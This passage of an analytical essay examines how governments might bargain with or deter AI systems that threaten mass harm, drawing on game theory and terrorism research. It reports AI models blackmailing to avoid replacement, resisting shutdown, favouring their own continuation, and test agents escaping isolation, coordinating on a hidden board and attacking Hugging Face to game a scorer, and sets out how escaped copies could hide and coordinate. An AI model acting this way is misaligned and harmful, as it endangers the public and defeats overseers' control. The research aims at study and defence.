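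The control versions suggest that the models were reacting to the threat of replacement. But the blackmail scenario did not test whether such a threat can deter a model, because Kyle meant to wipe the model whatever it did. Like Schelling's victim who expects to die anyway, the model had nothing to gain by behaving well. A test of deterrence would have to offer it survival in return for restraint. The scenario comes closer to showing that a system which expects to be destroyed may attack for that reason.

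It is also unclear what the models were trying to protect. In some versions, the model was told that its successor would share its goals, yet blackmail remained common. Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify this and that a wipe would end its ability to pursue its task. That could mean it valued its own survival, or only that it did not trust Kyle. In the leaking scenario, a conflict of goals was enough to lead to leaks, even when the model was in no danger.

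Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied shutdown more directly. It gave models a task and a mechanism that would switch them off before they finished, and some models interfered with the mechanism. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that one prompt ordered models to allow the shutdown and to prioritise this over any other instruction. Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs, up from 93%. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) notes a criticism by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who suggested that conflicting instructions might explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Palisade's researchers considered both explanations and thought that neither could fully account for the behaviour.

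To avoid this difficulty, Migliarini and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers. They gave each model the test scores of an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked which to use. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the replacement. If it recommended keeping the existing system in the first role but replacing it in the second, its role had overridden the evidence. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models reversed their recommendation this way more than 40% of the time. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

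The bias varied even within a single model. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, reversed itself in 41.6% of scenarios when it reasoned before answering and in 85.6% when it did not. Models also showed less bias when the researchers described the replacement as a continuation of the model, and more when they described it as a competitor. A government could not easily tell from such results how much a particular system would mind being destroyed. Some of the reversals may also occur because a model argues for whatever role it is given.

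Other researchers are cautious about inferring a motive from this behaviour. Choosing to stay on does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, and they covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

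### Survival instinct or science fiction

In *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety examples were conversations, and few showed a model using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

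The researchers tested part of this explanation by changing the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI was not named Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name. The researchers also trained a model on invented stories in which AI characters behaved well. The model misbehaved less in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on such stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

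Training a model on examples of models declining to misbehave in situations very like the test reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text.

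Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic was assessing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate after training on similar scenarios but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action in some other situation.

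If the models were imitating fiction, the tests are weak evidence that AI systems want to survive. The Next Web (2026) argues that the harm is the same even if an AI is only playing a villain. This holds for the victim of blackmail and for p, since an attack does the same harm whatever prompted it. The argument is less convincing for deterrence, because a system that wants to survive might accept a deal that spares it, while one acting out a story might follow the plot, and in many such stories the cornered machine fights to the end.

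Models can also be trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When replacement came up, the models trained this way in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) argued against it by pointing to unfinished work and lost working relationships. In one test conversation, a judge gave the model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it argued clearly for its own survival, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone.

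A system's attitude to its own destruction therefore appears to depend a good deal on how developers train it. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that a safe superintelligence should have no wish to preserve itself. If developers built such a system but got its other goals wrong, a government would lose one of the few things it could threaten. The system might still resist shutdown, because it could not pursue its goals while switched off.

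### What a target could still threaten

"Destroying the AI" can mean ending a copy, deleting the weights or preventing its goal from being achieved. How much each would matter to the system depends on what it values, and the differences are large if it cares only about its goal.

| What the target takes away | What would remain | How much the system would lose |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Other copies and the weights | Almost nothing |
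| Every set of the weights | Human helpers, and perhaps another system with the same goal | A great deal, unless someone else would carry on |
| Any chance of achieving the goal | Perhaps the system itself | Everything it wanted |

Suppose that carrying out a threat is worth 20 to a coercer, because it would make later threats more believable, and that retaliation has an even chance of succeeding. A human leader who values survival at 100 expects to lose 50 and holds back. An AI system that would lose only one copy, which it values at 1, expects to lose 0.5 and goes ahead. But if successful retaliation would end any chance of achieving a goal that the system values at 100, it also expects to lose 50 and holds back.

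Blackmailing models sometimes reasoned that being shut down would prevent them from pursuing their goals. In one sample that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, its assigned goal. If that reasoning reflected its actual motive, a credible promise that someone else would serve those interests might have removed its reason for blackmail. A credible threat to damage those interests might also have deterred it, at least if it had no other goals.

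Trager makes a similar case about human groups: a state may be able to deter even people who are willing to die if it threatens their political aims. To deter an AI system this way, the government would have to know the system's aim and have some power over whether the system achieved it. If the aim was to gain computing power, for instance, the government could threaten to destroy data centres and chip factories.

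Carrying out such a threat would wreck industries that the government's own economy depended on, perhaps in the middle of its own cities, so the AI system might doubt that the government would do it. Threatening to delete the weights would avoid much of this damage, but it would work only if the government could find every copy and the system believed that it could.

A government could instead demand an off-switch as part of a settlement. Goldstein expects this to be unusually hard to agree on, because a system that accepts an off-switch gives up power it would need to enforce the rest of the deal.

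Other measures could work even if threatening to destroy the system would not. The government could threaten human helpers with prison, which might lead some to abandon the operation or reveal where the weapon is. It could also give AI systems property and contract rights, as Goldstein proposes, so that they would lose profitable trade if they attacked.

Better protection against the weapon would work against any coercer, so the government would not need to know the coercer's attitude to death. If vaccines, shelters or medical supplies reduced L from 1000 to 400 in the human case, the largest demand the government would meet would fall from 200 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 − 50 = 50.

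### Objections to threatening AI systems

There are ethical reasons not to control AI systems by threatening them. Some future systems might suffer or have interests that deserve moral weight. People would have created them, chosen how to train them and put them to work with no way to decline. Punishing such a system for refusing to cooperate would be hard to defend, and any punishment would seem to have to meet at least the standards that apply to punishing people, such as proportion and humane treatment.

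The practical objection is that some threats fail, and if powerful AI systems and governments routinely committed to retaliation, a few failures could be disastrous for everyone. People who threatened AI systems first would also give those systems a reason to make threats in return.

A system might also adopt a policy of ignoring threats because giving in would encourage more of them. Governments give the same reason for refusing to bargain with terrorists, but in this case the humans would be the ones making the threats.

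These objections are strongest against developers who plan to control their own systems through fear. A government that already faces a threat of mass casualties did not start the exchange, and disabling the weapon or the computers behind it would be self-defence. A threat to destroy whatever the system cares about after an attack is harder to justify, because carrying it out would protect no one. The threat could also backfire during the standoff. If the system expected the government to destroy everything it valued whether or not it attacked, it would have no reason to wait.

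## Many copies: survival, discipline and shared reputation

A government can eliminate an AI system by deleting its weights only if it finds every copy. The weights are a computer file, so a system that has escaped its developer's control could store and run them in several places at once. Suppose it has copies at 20 hidden sites and searchers have a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one copy would survive about 88% of the time. A single human leader facing the same searchers would escape 10% of the time.

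The 88% figure depends on the searches being independent. The sites might share a payment account, a supplier or a software flaw, and a single clue could then expose them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a clue, and the searchers otherwise have an 80% chance of finding each site. Each site still has a 90% chance of being found, but the chance that at least one survives falls to 49%.

This difference affects how much the system can demand. As in the earlier example where the search itself causes no loss, the government's expected loss is 300 times the chance that the search fails if it refuses, and 100 plus whatever the system demands if it complies.

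| Hiding places | Chance that at least one survives | Largest demand the government would meet |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 10% | None |
| 20 sites, with an even chance that one clue exposes them all | 49% | 48 |
| 20 sites that searchers must find independently | 88% | 164 |

The table is based on the assumptions that complying means giving up the search and that any surviving site could carry out the threat. The second assumption is doubtful, because weapons are much harder to copy than software. If the system has 20 sites but only one weapon, finding the weapon ends the immediate threat however many copies survive. The surviving copies could only try to build another weapon.

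### When a group loses its leader

Human groups can also replace a dead leader with a deputy. Researchers disagree about how well this works. The political scientist Jenna Jordan concluded in 2009 that killing or capturing leaders was a misguided strategy. She examined whether groups survived for more than two years after the loss. Most did, and some seemed to last longer than they would have otherwise.

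Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, objected that the damage might take more than two years to show. He followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. He estimated that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on whether he assumed that the loss affects a group permanently, for two years, or only in the year it happens.

Such a comparison can mislead if governments tend to catch the leaders of groups that are already failing. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. He examined 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents. After successful attempts, wars were more likely to end, governments were more likely to win, and insurgent attacks became less frequent and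 less intense. Johnston cautions that removing a leader is no "silver bullet" and works best as part of a wider campaign.

Jordan (2012) replied to both in *Article Review 15*. She noted that only 30% of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader ended within two years. If a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may be responsible. She added that Johnston studied insurgents, a different population from terrorist groups, and that his data stopped in 2003. She and Price agree that losing a leader has little effect on groups more than twenty years old. Jordan later examined Hamas in *Leadership Decapitation*. Citing the book, NDU Press (2023) reports that Hamas's leadership had survived 81 targeting incidents, with help from a well-structured bureaucracy and community support.

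Much of this dispute concerns how easily groups can replace their leaders. Price argues that removing a leader works only if the leader matters to the group's success and is hard to replace. A leader that is one of many copies of an AI system may meet neither condition, because any copy could take over with the same abilities and, presumably, the same aims. The new leader might still lack what the old one knew, such as where the weapon was or what the target had already conceded. The copies could share this information, but each message would give searchers something to trace.

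Johnston similarly argues that splitting into small cells may weaken a human group, because cells that cannot communicate safely struggle to organise large attacks. Jordan answers that groups that were already decentralised withstood the loss of a leader better. An AI system would face a sharp conflict, because its sites are safest when they have no contact with each other, but without contact the copies could act together only if they made the same decisions separately.

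### Spoilers and splinter groups

Acting together matters because a single breach can wreck a settlement. Human groups often contain people who would rather keep fighting than accept their leaders' deal. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, the political scientist Stephen Stedman calls them spoilers, a term that also covers leaders who turn to violence because they think peace threatens their power.

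Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, argue that extremist violence exploits mistrust between negotiating moderates. After an attack, the government cannot tell whether the other side's leaders could not prevent it or never meant to keep their word.

Suppose a government in talks with a group thinks there is a 70% chance that the group's leaders are sincere. If they are sincere, there is a 20% chance that a splinter group attacks anyway, and if they are not, there is a 60% chance of an attack. After an attack, the government's estimate that the leaders are sincere falls to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.18), or 44%. The splinter group has seriously damaged the talks even though nothing about the leaders has changed.

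The historical record supports the concern, though spoilers often fail. Michael Findley and Joseph Young found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes during civil wars, according to American University (2016). But Reiter (2016) concluded from a global dataset that spoiling threatens peace only under specific conditions. It can also strengthen an agreement by exposing flaws in it and forcing the parties to recommit.

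A group that stays united can also break a settlement. Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (National Research Council edition, 2000) describes how Jonas Savimbi rejected Angola's 1992 election results and returned the country to a civil war that killed about 300,000 people. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled and threatened to go back to war, but eventually joined parliamentary politics. Stedman attributes such differences mainly to the role outside powers played in protecting the peace.

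### Would copies hold together?

Copies of one AI system might not form splinter groups, but having many copies can still put a settlement at risk. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of breaking the settlement and they decide independently, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance stays at 0.1% if they all decide alike.

Suppose also that any one copy could carry out the whole threat. A stray copy might attack whether or not the government complies, so independent copies raise both p and q. In the human case, p would rise from 0.6 to about 0.85 and q from 0.1 to about 0.67, and the largest demand the government would meet would fall from 200 to 42. If all the copies decided alike, the largest demand would stay at almost exactly 200.

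The advantage of deciding alike disappears if each copy controls only a thousandth of the harm. Whether or not the copies decide alike, on average one in the thousand breaks the settlement. Independent copies would probably cause at least one small attack but rarely more than three. Copies that decide alike would almost always cause none, but very occasionally all 1,000 would attack at once. The expected loss is the same, so a risk-neutral government would be indifferent, though a real one might well fear the 1,000 simultaneous attacks more.

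Copies of an AI with the same weights may still make different decisions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies that have read different messages may reach different conclusions. A developer could reduce the randomness, but copies at separate sites would still receive different information. An accident in 2026 provides some evidence of how closely copies would agree in a crisis.

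### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, attributes about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

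OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with help from a Redwood researcher. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a week of activity. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents, each a separate run of a model, apart from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in.

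The agents also organised themselves. One ran several large projects and sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others adopted rules for holding or vetoing risky actions. When the colleague responsible for a shared file went silent, one agent tested its own backup, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then stepped in. The colleague later thanked it. In another case an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Elsewhere an agent discovered that someone had changed a shared file despite its request to hold off.

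Participation on this scale does not prove that copies decide alike, because the total would look much the same if each agent had an independent 90% chance of joining. Hundreds of agents changing course together after one reported a success is better evidence that their decisions are linked.

Keeping a promise also requires more discipline from the group than attacking does. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but this made no practical difference because hundreds of others carried on. If the group had promised not to attack, a single agent that disagreed could have broken the promise. Agreement above 90% is therefore high enough for an attack, but far too low for a settlement that any one copy could break.

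#### Why the agents cooperated

Wijk and colleagues concluded that many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and wanted to trick the program that scored their work. Early accounts had instead described an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. In the METR investigation, an AI classifier reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

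The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check their records to see whether they had solved the task in the approved way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out. A group of copies can therefore coordinate well around an error, since extra members may repeat a mistaken belief rather than correct it. Human groups also persuade themselves of false things, but their members at least start with different experience.

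Many agents gave up some of their own chance of success to help the others. Some near the end of their run volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their task. One promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it appears to have gone ahead, reasoning that the benefit to the group outweighed its own loss. But the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

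Training may explain some of this cooperation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Copies of a model without that history might cooperate less.

The attack also provides a rough test of what happens when AI agents lose their leaders. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of leadership may not have caused the drop, because the agents had also failed to find what they wanted and many ordinary members stopped along with the coordinators. The next day, a new coordinator was directing other agents. An earlier handover had gone smoothly, with the agent that started the board passing its notes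 to a newcomer that had the same task and far more time left.

#### How they differed from a coercer

The agents made no demands of Hugging Face and offered it nothing in return for compliance. They attacked it to gather information that would help them pass a test. A coercer has to reveal its threat, whereas these agents wanted to hide their cheating from the scorer. Their cooperation also faced little outside pressure, because nobody offered any of them a better deal for abandoning the others.

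A government facing an AI coercer might promise to let one copy continue its work if that copy revealed the other sites. Human groups lose members to such offers, and Johnston notes that people inside militant groups sometimes provide the intelligence that governments use to find their leaders. An AI copy that shares the other copies' goal would gain little by betraying them, unless the government offered something that served the goal better. The Hugging Face agents shared a general aim, but each also had its own task, which makes their willingness to help one another more notable.

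The investigators did not consider whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that any redaction important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

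### One reputation for every copy

If copies behave alike, one copy's behavior is evidence about the others. If one broke a promise, other governments would doubt every copy, so the system could lose far more from cheating than a small terrorist group would. Phillips calculated that, on average, about half of terrorist groups end within their first year, so many have few later bargains to protect.

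Suppose a coercer gains 50 by breaking a promise, and each later bargain is worth 10 if others still trust it. A human group that expects three more bargains would lose only 30, so it would cheat. An AI system with 20 copies, each bargaining with a different government and expecting three more bargains, would lose 600 if one copy cheated. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep that copy honest, which lowers q.

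But if all 20 copies cheated at once, the same system could gain 1,000 and would still lose only 600. A shared reputation can therefore prevent copies from cheating separately but fail to stop them from cheating together, which would be easier for copies that decide alike. Governments could reduce this danger by arranging for the system's promises to fall due at different times. If the system is bargaining with only one government and expects no later bargains, its shared reputation gives it no reason to keep its word.

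Reputation affects threats as well. If one copy backed down after a government called its bluff, other governments might expect the rest to do the same. The system would therefore have a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so served no other purpose, which raises p.

A system known for tight control would also find it harder to convince a government that an attack was an accident. In the earlier calculation, an attack reduced the government's belief in the leaders' sincerity only from 70% to 44%, because a splinter group might have been responsible. If the government thought a sincere AI system had just a 1% chance of losing control of a copy, the same attack would reduce its belief to about 4%. Human leaders can blame extremists, sometimes truthfully. An AI system might claim that someone had altered the copy that carried out the attack, but this would be hard to check.

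All this depends on governments learning about the breach and linking it to the right system. Two coercers with different names might run on the same weights, and an outsider might attack in a system's name to wreck its settlement. Even the Hugging Face agents had trouble with identity when one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action the group did not want. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

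### Studying a copy that the developer kept

An AI system that escapes usually leaves its original weights behind. If the developer still has them, it can run the same model in simulated standoffs and vary the offer, the deadline or the chance of discovery. The developer could look for the smallest concession the model accepts and count how often the model keeps its promises. Searchers may also find hidden copies that can be studied. If they have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they will find 18 on average.

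Governments can interrogate captured members of a terrorist group or study past behaviour, but they cannot rerun a negotiation with its leader a thousand times from the same starting point. Some scholars prefer capturing leaders to killing them because a captive can provide information, but according to Jordan's review, Price found no statistically clear difference between the two in how much they shortened a group's life.

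Even a large number of tests could miss rare failures. If a developer ran 1,000 simulated settlements and the model broke none of them, the developer could be 95% confident that the model's true rate of breaking settlements was below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, if 1,000 copies each decided independently whether to keep a real settlement, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would break it.

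Tests also have to resemble the real situation. Anthropic's blackmail experiments suggested that models may behave better when they suspect a test. An escaped copy may have received further training or read messages that the retained copy has never seen. The Hugging Face agents changed their plans after finding the message board, so a test of one agent alone could have missed much of what they did together.

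Wijk and colleagues also could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, so they had to work from records. Those records included the agents' written reasoning, in which many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The agents showed little interest in altering this reasoning, but about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. A coercer running on its own computers would leave the developer no such records.

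The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log misbehaviour by AI agents and routinely investigate the motives behind the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers. This research would be more useful before a standoff than during one. METR's investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days and substantially revised their findings when OpenAI gave them more data. A government facing a deadline might have to act on the initial findings.

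The system could use the same method. It would hold its own weights, so it could rehearse the standoff, learn which of its habits the developer had probably discovered, and try to change them.

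## Commitments enforced by code

A shared reputation gives an AI system a reason to keep its word only if it expects later bargains. A system that could bind itself in software would not need that reason, because it would be unable to break its word. But the target would have to be able to check the software, and software can enforce a threat more easily than a promise.

### How people bind themselves

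*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that it either can't back out or would be worse off if it did. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

A politician who breaks a public vow loses face, and a firm that cheats one customer may lose the next. People can also commit themselves by giving up control. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash.

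Businesses can also sign contracts that courts will enforce, or leave a deposit with someone both sides trust. Terrorist groups can seldom do either, and their remaining methods tend to strengthen the threat while weakening the promise. A leader who publicly vows to attack unless the government frees prisoners will lose standing with his followers if he backs down, which raises p, but they may also turn on him if he accepts a compromise, which raises q. Handing a bomb to a cell that the leaders cannot recall also raises both, because they can't stop the attack even after a settlement. A good reputation would support both the threat and the promise, but many groups end before they can build one.

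Hammond and colleagues expect machines to be able to make some promises that people cannot, such as a promise to erase private information, since people cannot forget at will. They also call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because an agent that can bind itself to cooperate can usually also bind itself to a threat.

### A threat game with readable programs

Program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is the standard model of commitments that the other side can read. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

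Suppose a coercer makes a demand. If the target concedes, it loses 150 directly, plus the usual 50 for yielding to this particular party, and the coercer gains 150. If the coercer attacks, the target loses 1000 and the coercer loses 30. Neither side expects to bargain again.

| Target | Coercer | Coercer's result | Target's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Holds back | +150 | −200 |
| Complies | Attacks | +120 | −1200 |
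| Refuses | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Attacks | −30 | −1000 |

Without readable programs, the threat is empty. The coercer does better by holding back whatever the target does, and the target knows this, so it refuses. Programs can change the result as follows:

1. The coercer submits a program that works out from the target's code whether the target will comply. The program holds back if so and attacks if not.
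2. The target, expecting this, submits a program that contains a copy of the coercer's program. It complies if the code it receives matches the copy exactly, and otherwise refuses.
3. When the programs run, the target's program finds a match and complies. The coercer's program traces the target's code, finds that it leads to compliance, and holds back.

Neither player gains by switching strategies. If the target refused, it would lose 1000 instead of 200. If the coercer removed the threat, or planned to attack after compliance, its program would no longer match the target's copy, and the coercer would get nothing.

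The target can therefore check both the threat and the promise before anyone acts. In the compliance rule, k and p rise to 1 and q falls to 0, so the largest demand the target would meet is 1000 − 50 = 950, compared with 200 in the human case.

The same game also has an equilibrium in which the coercer gets nothing. If the target's program always refuses, the coercer would gain nothing and lose 30 by attacking, so its best program does not attack. This is an example of Tennenholtz's general result, described in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), that the program equilibria of a game are its individually rational outcomes. These are the outcomes that give each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. If the size of the demand is open, they range from no concession to one that lowers the target's payoff by almost 1000. Readable programs can therefore make a threat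 believable, but they do not determine whose commitment prevails.

### What the target would have to check

A real government would not submit a program. An AI coercer would instead show its own code and wait to see whether the government complied. To rely on that code, the government would have to know that:

- it can read the code well enough to predict what the code will do;
- this code is what actually runs;
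- the code controls the weapon;
- no other copy of the system can override it.

The code also needs a reliable way to tell whether the government has complied. It can easily confirm a digital payment, but to confirm that troops had left a province, it would have to rely on reports or images that someone could fake.

A concealed weapon makes most of these conditions hard to show. The coercer could publish its code without revealing where the weapon was. But an inspector who traced the connection from the computer to the weapon would learn the location of both, and the government could then seize them. Hammond and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that might let someone prove what a computer has done while keeping the data private. These could show that a certain program had produced a certain output, but not that a hidden weapon is controlled by that output or that no second weapon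 exists.

If the government is 80% sure of each of the four conditions, and its doubts are independent, it is only 41% sure that all four hold. Suppose it trusts the promise completely if they all hold, and otherwise trusts it as much as a human group's. In the human case, q would fall from 0.1 to about 0.06, and the largest demand would rise from 200 to about 220. A fully verified promise would raise it to 250.

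Like human groups, an AI system in hiding would have to conceal its weapons, so it would gain much less from code than the theory suggests. A system strong enough to defend its sites openly, like the one in Shulman's scenario, could let inspectors in, but they could not easily rule out a copy somewhere else.

### Reading someone else's code

Researchers have studied the reading of code more closely than the other three conditions. In the threat game, the target's program does this by comparing the code with a stored copy. This method is simple but fragile, because changing a single character breaks the match even if the program's behavior stays the same.

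Duclaux and colleagues study a more robust approach, in which a program searches for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. Their main example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. A program they call DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's.

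Another approach is for each program to run the other and see what it does, but these simulations could go on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution in which each program has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain eventually ends. This method is easy to implement and works even on programs that are hard to interpret. It becomes harder with three players, because each simulation can start almost two more. The same problem could arise when a coercer threatens several governments at once.

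Any program also needs a default action in case it never reaches a decision. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the default might be to betray the other player. The choice matters more if the program controls a weapon. Holding back by default weakens the threat, since the target might hope to jam the program. But if the program attacks by default, it might get stuck and attack a target that has already complied, which weakens the promise to spare those who comply.

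These methods have worked poorly on programs written by opponents. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

#### Tests with language models

Language models may be better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had also scrambled every other name in the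 code. Models were less accurate when strategies made random choices.

An accuracy of 88% would not make a coercer's promise reassuring. Suppose the government initially thinks the code is equally likely to spare it after compliance or to attack anyway. If a reader with this accuracy reports that the promise is genuine, there is still a 12% chance that it is not, so q would be 0.12, slightly worse than the human group's 0.1. Newer models are probably better readers than o4-mini, but the strategies came from a public research library, and a coercer could write its code to mislead.

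Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied deception. They had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and rewrite them over ten rounds. Before each rewrite, a copy could read its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies to deceive when it helped. Only these copies used feints with any frequency, where a feint is a program designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Using them did not make the copies score much better than their opponents.

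The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the models mostly adapted to how their opponents had played. A government facing a single threat of mass casualties would have no earlier rounds to learn from, so it would depend more on reading the code correctly.

If an AI coercer is a language model, its decisions come from its weights, which nobody can read like a short program. The coercer could hand control of the weapon to a simpler program, but that program would be worse at handling situations its author had not foreseen.

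Glass writes each strategy as a short document in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player reads the other's document and decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each document implied. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with players who would share with it came first, and the one that always kept everything came last. But Glass found that a model judging such documents can misread a cooperative strategy as an exploitative one. A government could read such a document without technical help, but it would still have to know whether the coercer would follow it.

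Partial information can also support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that have only some information about each other, such as that they belong to the same family of models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, cooperation increased as the programs got more information about each other. This would probably help an AI coercer's copies cooperate more than it would reassure a government, because the copies could inspect each other without revealing the weapon's location to an enemy.

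These experiments suggest that AI systems can often predict what simple programs will do. But none of them tested a threat, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a target would yield to one after reading the code behind it.

### Why a threat is easier to bind than a promise

An AI system binds itself to a threat by giving up its ability to stop one weapon, but binding itself to a promise not to attack requires giving up every means of attack, including any spare weapon and any copy of itself that might break the promise.

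A promise of restraint must also be kept indefinitely. The system could delete its design for a weapon after a settlement, much as Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI system erasing private information. But the target would not know whether another copy had kept the design or whether the system could recreate it.

Automating the threat can make the promise not to attack those who comply less reliable, because an automatic attack might happen by mistake. The nearest human precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues also describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. If operators could step in to prevent such an error, they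 could also call off the attack after a refusal, which would make the threat less credible.

Invented values for p and q show how much each change could be worth. The other terms are those of the human case.

| What the code does | p | q | Largest demand the target would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Binds the promise | 0.6 | 0.02 | 240 |
| Binds the threat | 0.95 | 0.1 | 375 |
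| Binds both | 0.95 | 0.02 | 415 |
| Binds the threat, but may attack by mistake | 0.95 | 0.35 | 250 |

Binding the promise adds little here because the target already trusts the human group fairly well. If the target distrusted the coercer enough that q started at 0.5, the largest demand would be zero. Binding the threat would then raise it to 175, and binding the promise would raise it to 240. A target might well distrust an AI system this much, and binding the promise would then help the system more than binding the threat, even though the promise is harder to bind.

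#### Ransomware

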